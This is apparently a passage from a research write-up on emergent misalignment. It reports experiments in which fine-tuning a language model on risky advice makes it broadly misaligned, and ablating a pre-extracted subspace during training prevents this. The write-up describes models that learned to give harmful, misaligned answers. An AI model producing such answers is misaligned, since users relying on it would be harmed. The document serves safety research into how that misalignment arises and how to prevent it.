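The second row is ambiguous when model B has backup routes, since removing one route could leave misalignment to continue through another. Removing v_A and v_B together would help resolve this. If that lowers misalignment more than removing v_B alone, model B was using both.

Removing a direction can also increase misalignment, as it did when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a medical model. This doesn't fit any row of the table, and the researcher should first check whether the controls cause an increase too. The researcher should also run the test from B to A and over several pairs of seeds, using runs as the unit of analysis.

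### New solutions and recruited ones

If the transfer test succeeds, the two fine-tuned models share a mechanism, but fine-tuning may not have created it. Both runs might have built the same new structure, or both might have learned to use one that the base model already had.

Nadaf tested the second account by preventing fine-tuning from using such a structure. Before any harmful training, he extracted up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 from the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers. He then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while ablating these directions at every step, which also blocked the training signal through them. He turned the ablation off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned without access to these directions.

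In a separate experiment, he took a published fine-tune that was already misaligned and removed the subspace only while it answered questions.

| Model and intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune, three seeds | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed during training, three seeds | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed during training, three seeds | 27.5% |
| Published fine-tune, unchanged | 27.9% |
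| Subspace removed from the published fine-tune | 17.7% |
| Random subspace removed from the published fine-tune | 28.2% |

Removing the same subspace, fixed in advance, during training prevented broad misalignment with all three seeds, as one would expect if every run needed that subspace to become misaligned. A second pass through the training data might have given the model time to become misaligned in another way, but it raised the rate to only 0.024%. Removing the subspace also worked on the extreme-sports data, where the rate fell from 25.9% to 0.0%.

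However, the model also lost the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach. The share of in-domain answers that followed the bad-advice pattern fell from 90.2% to zero, although Nadaf had required beforehand that it stay within 5 points. He measured this behaviour and broad misalignment with the same alignment score, so any intervention that makes all answers more aligned will lower both. Still, the removal may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all, or even from playing a bad character. If so, the experiment does not show that a model that has learned the narrow task needs this subspace to become broadly misaligned.

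A more informative version of the experiment would continue training until the model fits the harmful data as well as an ordinary fine-tune does. If broad misalignment were still absent, the evidence for recruitment would be much stronger. If it appeared, the researcher could extract its direction and examine the new solution.

Removing the subspace after training cut misalignment by only 36%, with a 95% interval from 17 to 52%. Nadaf suggests that the finished model may also express misalignment through other routes, or that removal at this stage may be a weaker intervention, but his data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If there are other routes, models trained from different seeds could share the recruited structure and differ in those routes.

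The structure may also be hard to detect in the weight updates. When Nadaf kept the weight updates, instead of the activations, from pointing along the subspace, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. He trained fewer matrices in this experiment than in the activation experiment, so the two are not exactly comparable. But the result suggests that runs can use a common subspace without writing to it directly, so a low cosine between their weight updates would not rule out recruitment.

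All of these results come from one base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The random control was a single draw, repeated over three training seeds, and Nadaf did not run a control that carried a similar share of the activations. The subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant character (mean cosine 0.565), but removing only the part perpendicular to that direction still gave 0.0% misalignment, so the overlap does not explain the result. The model had already been through instruction training, so we don't know whether the structure came from pretraining or from that later stage.

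Drake and Eberstadt tested a related intervention during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They pushed the activations away from the misalignment direction instead of removing the component along it. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while random directions left it at or below the usual level, and the result held across three training seeds. As Nadaf summarises their explanation, the push makes the component negative, and training compensates for this. The compensation would presumably remain in the weights after the push stops. The direction evidently affects training in this setting too, but the experiment does not show that it is necessary for training.

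The transfer test can help distinguish recruited solutions from new ones if it includes a third direction, v₀, extracted from the base model before fine-tuning. If removing v₀ reduces misalignment in both seeds as much as removing their own directions does, their shared mechanism probably existed before fine-tuning. If v_A and v_B transfer between the seeds but v₀ has no effect in either, training more likely built the same structure twice. The second result would be better evidence that training itself converges, provided that v₀ was a fair attempt to find the structure in the base model.
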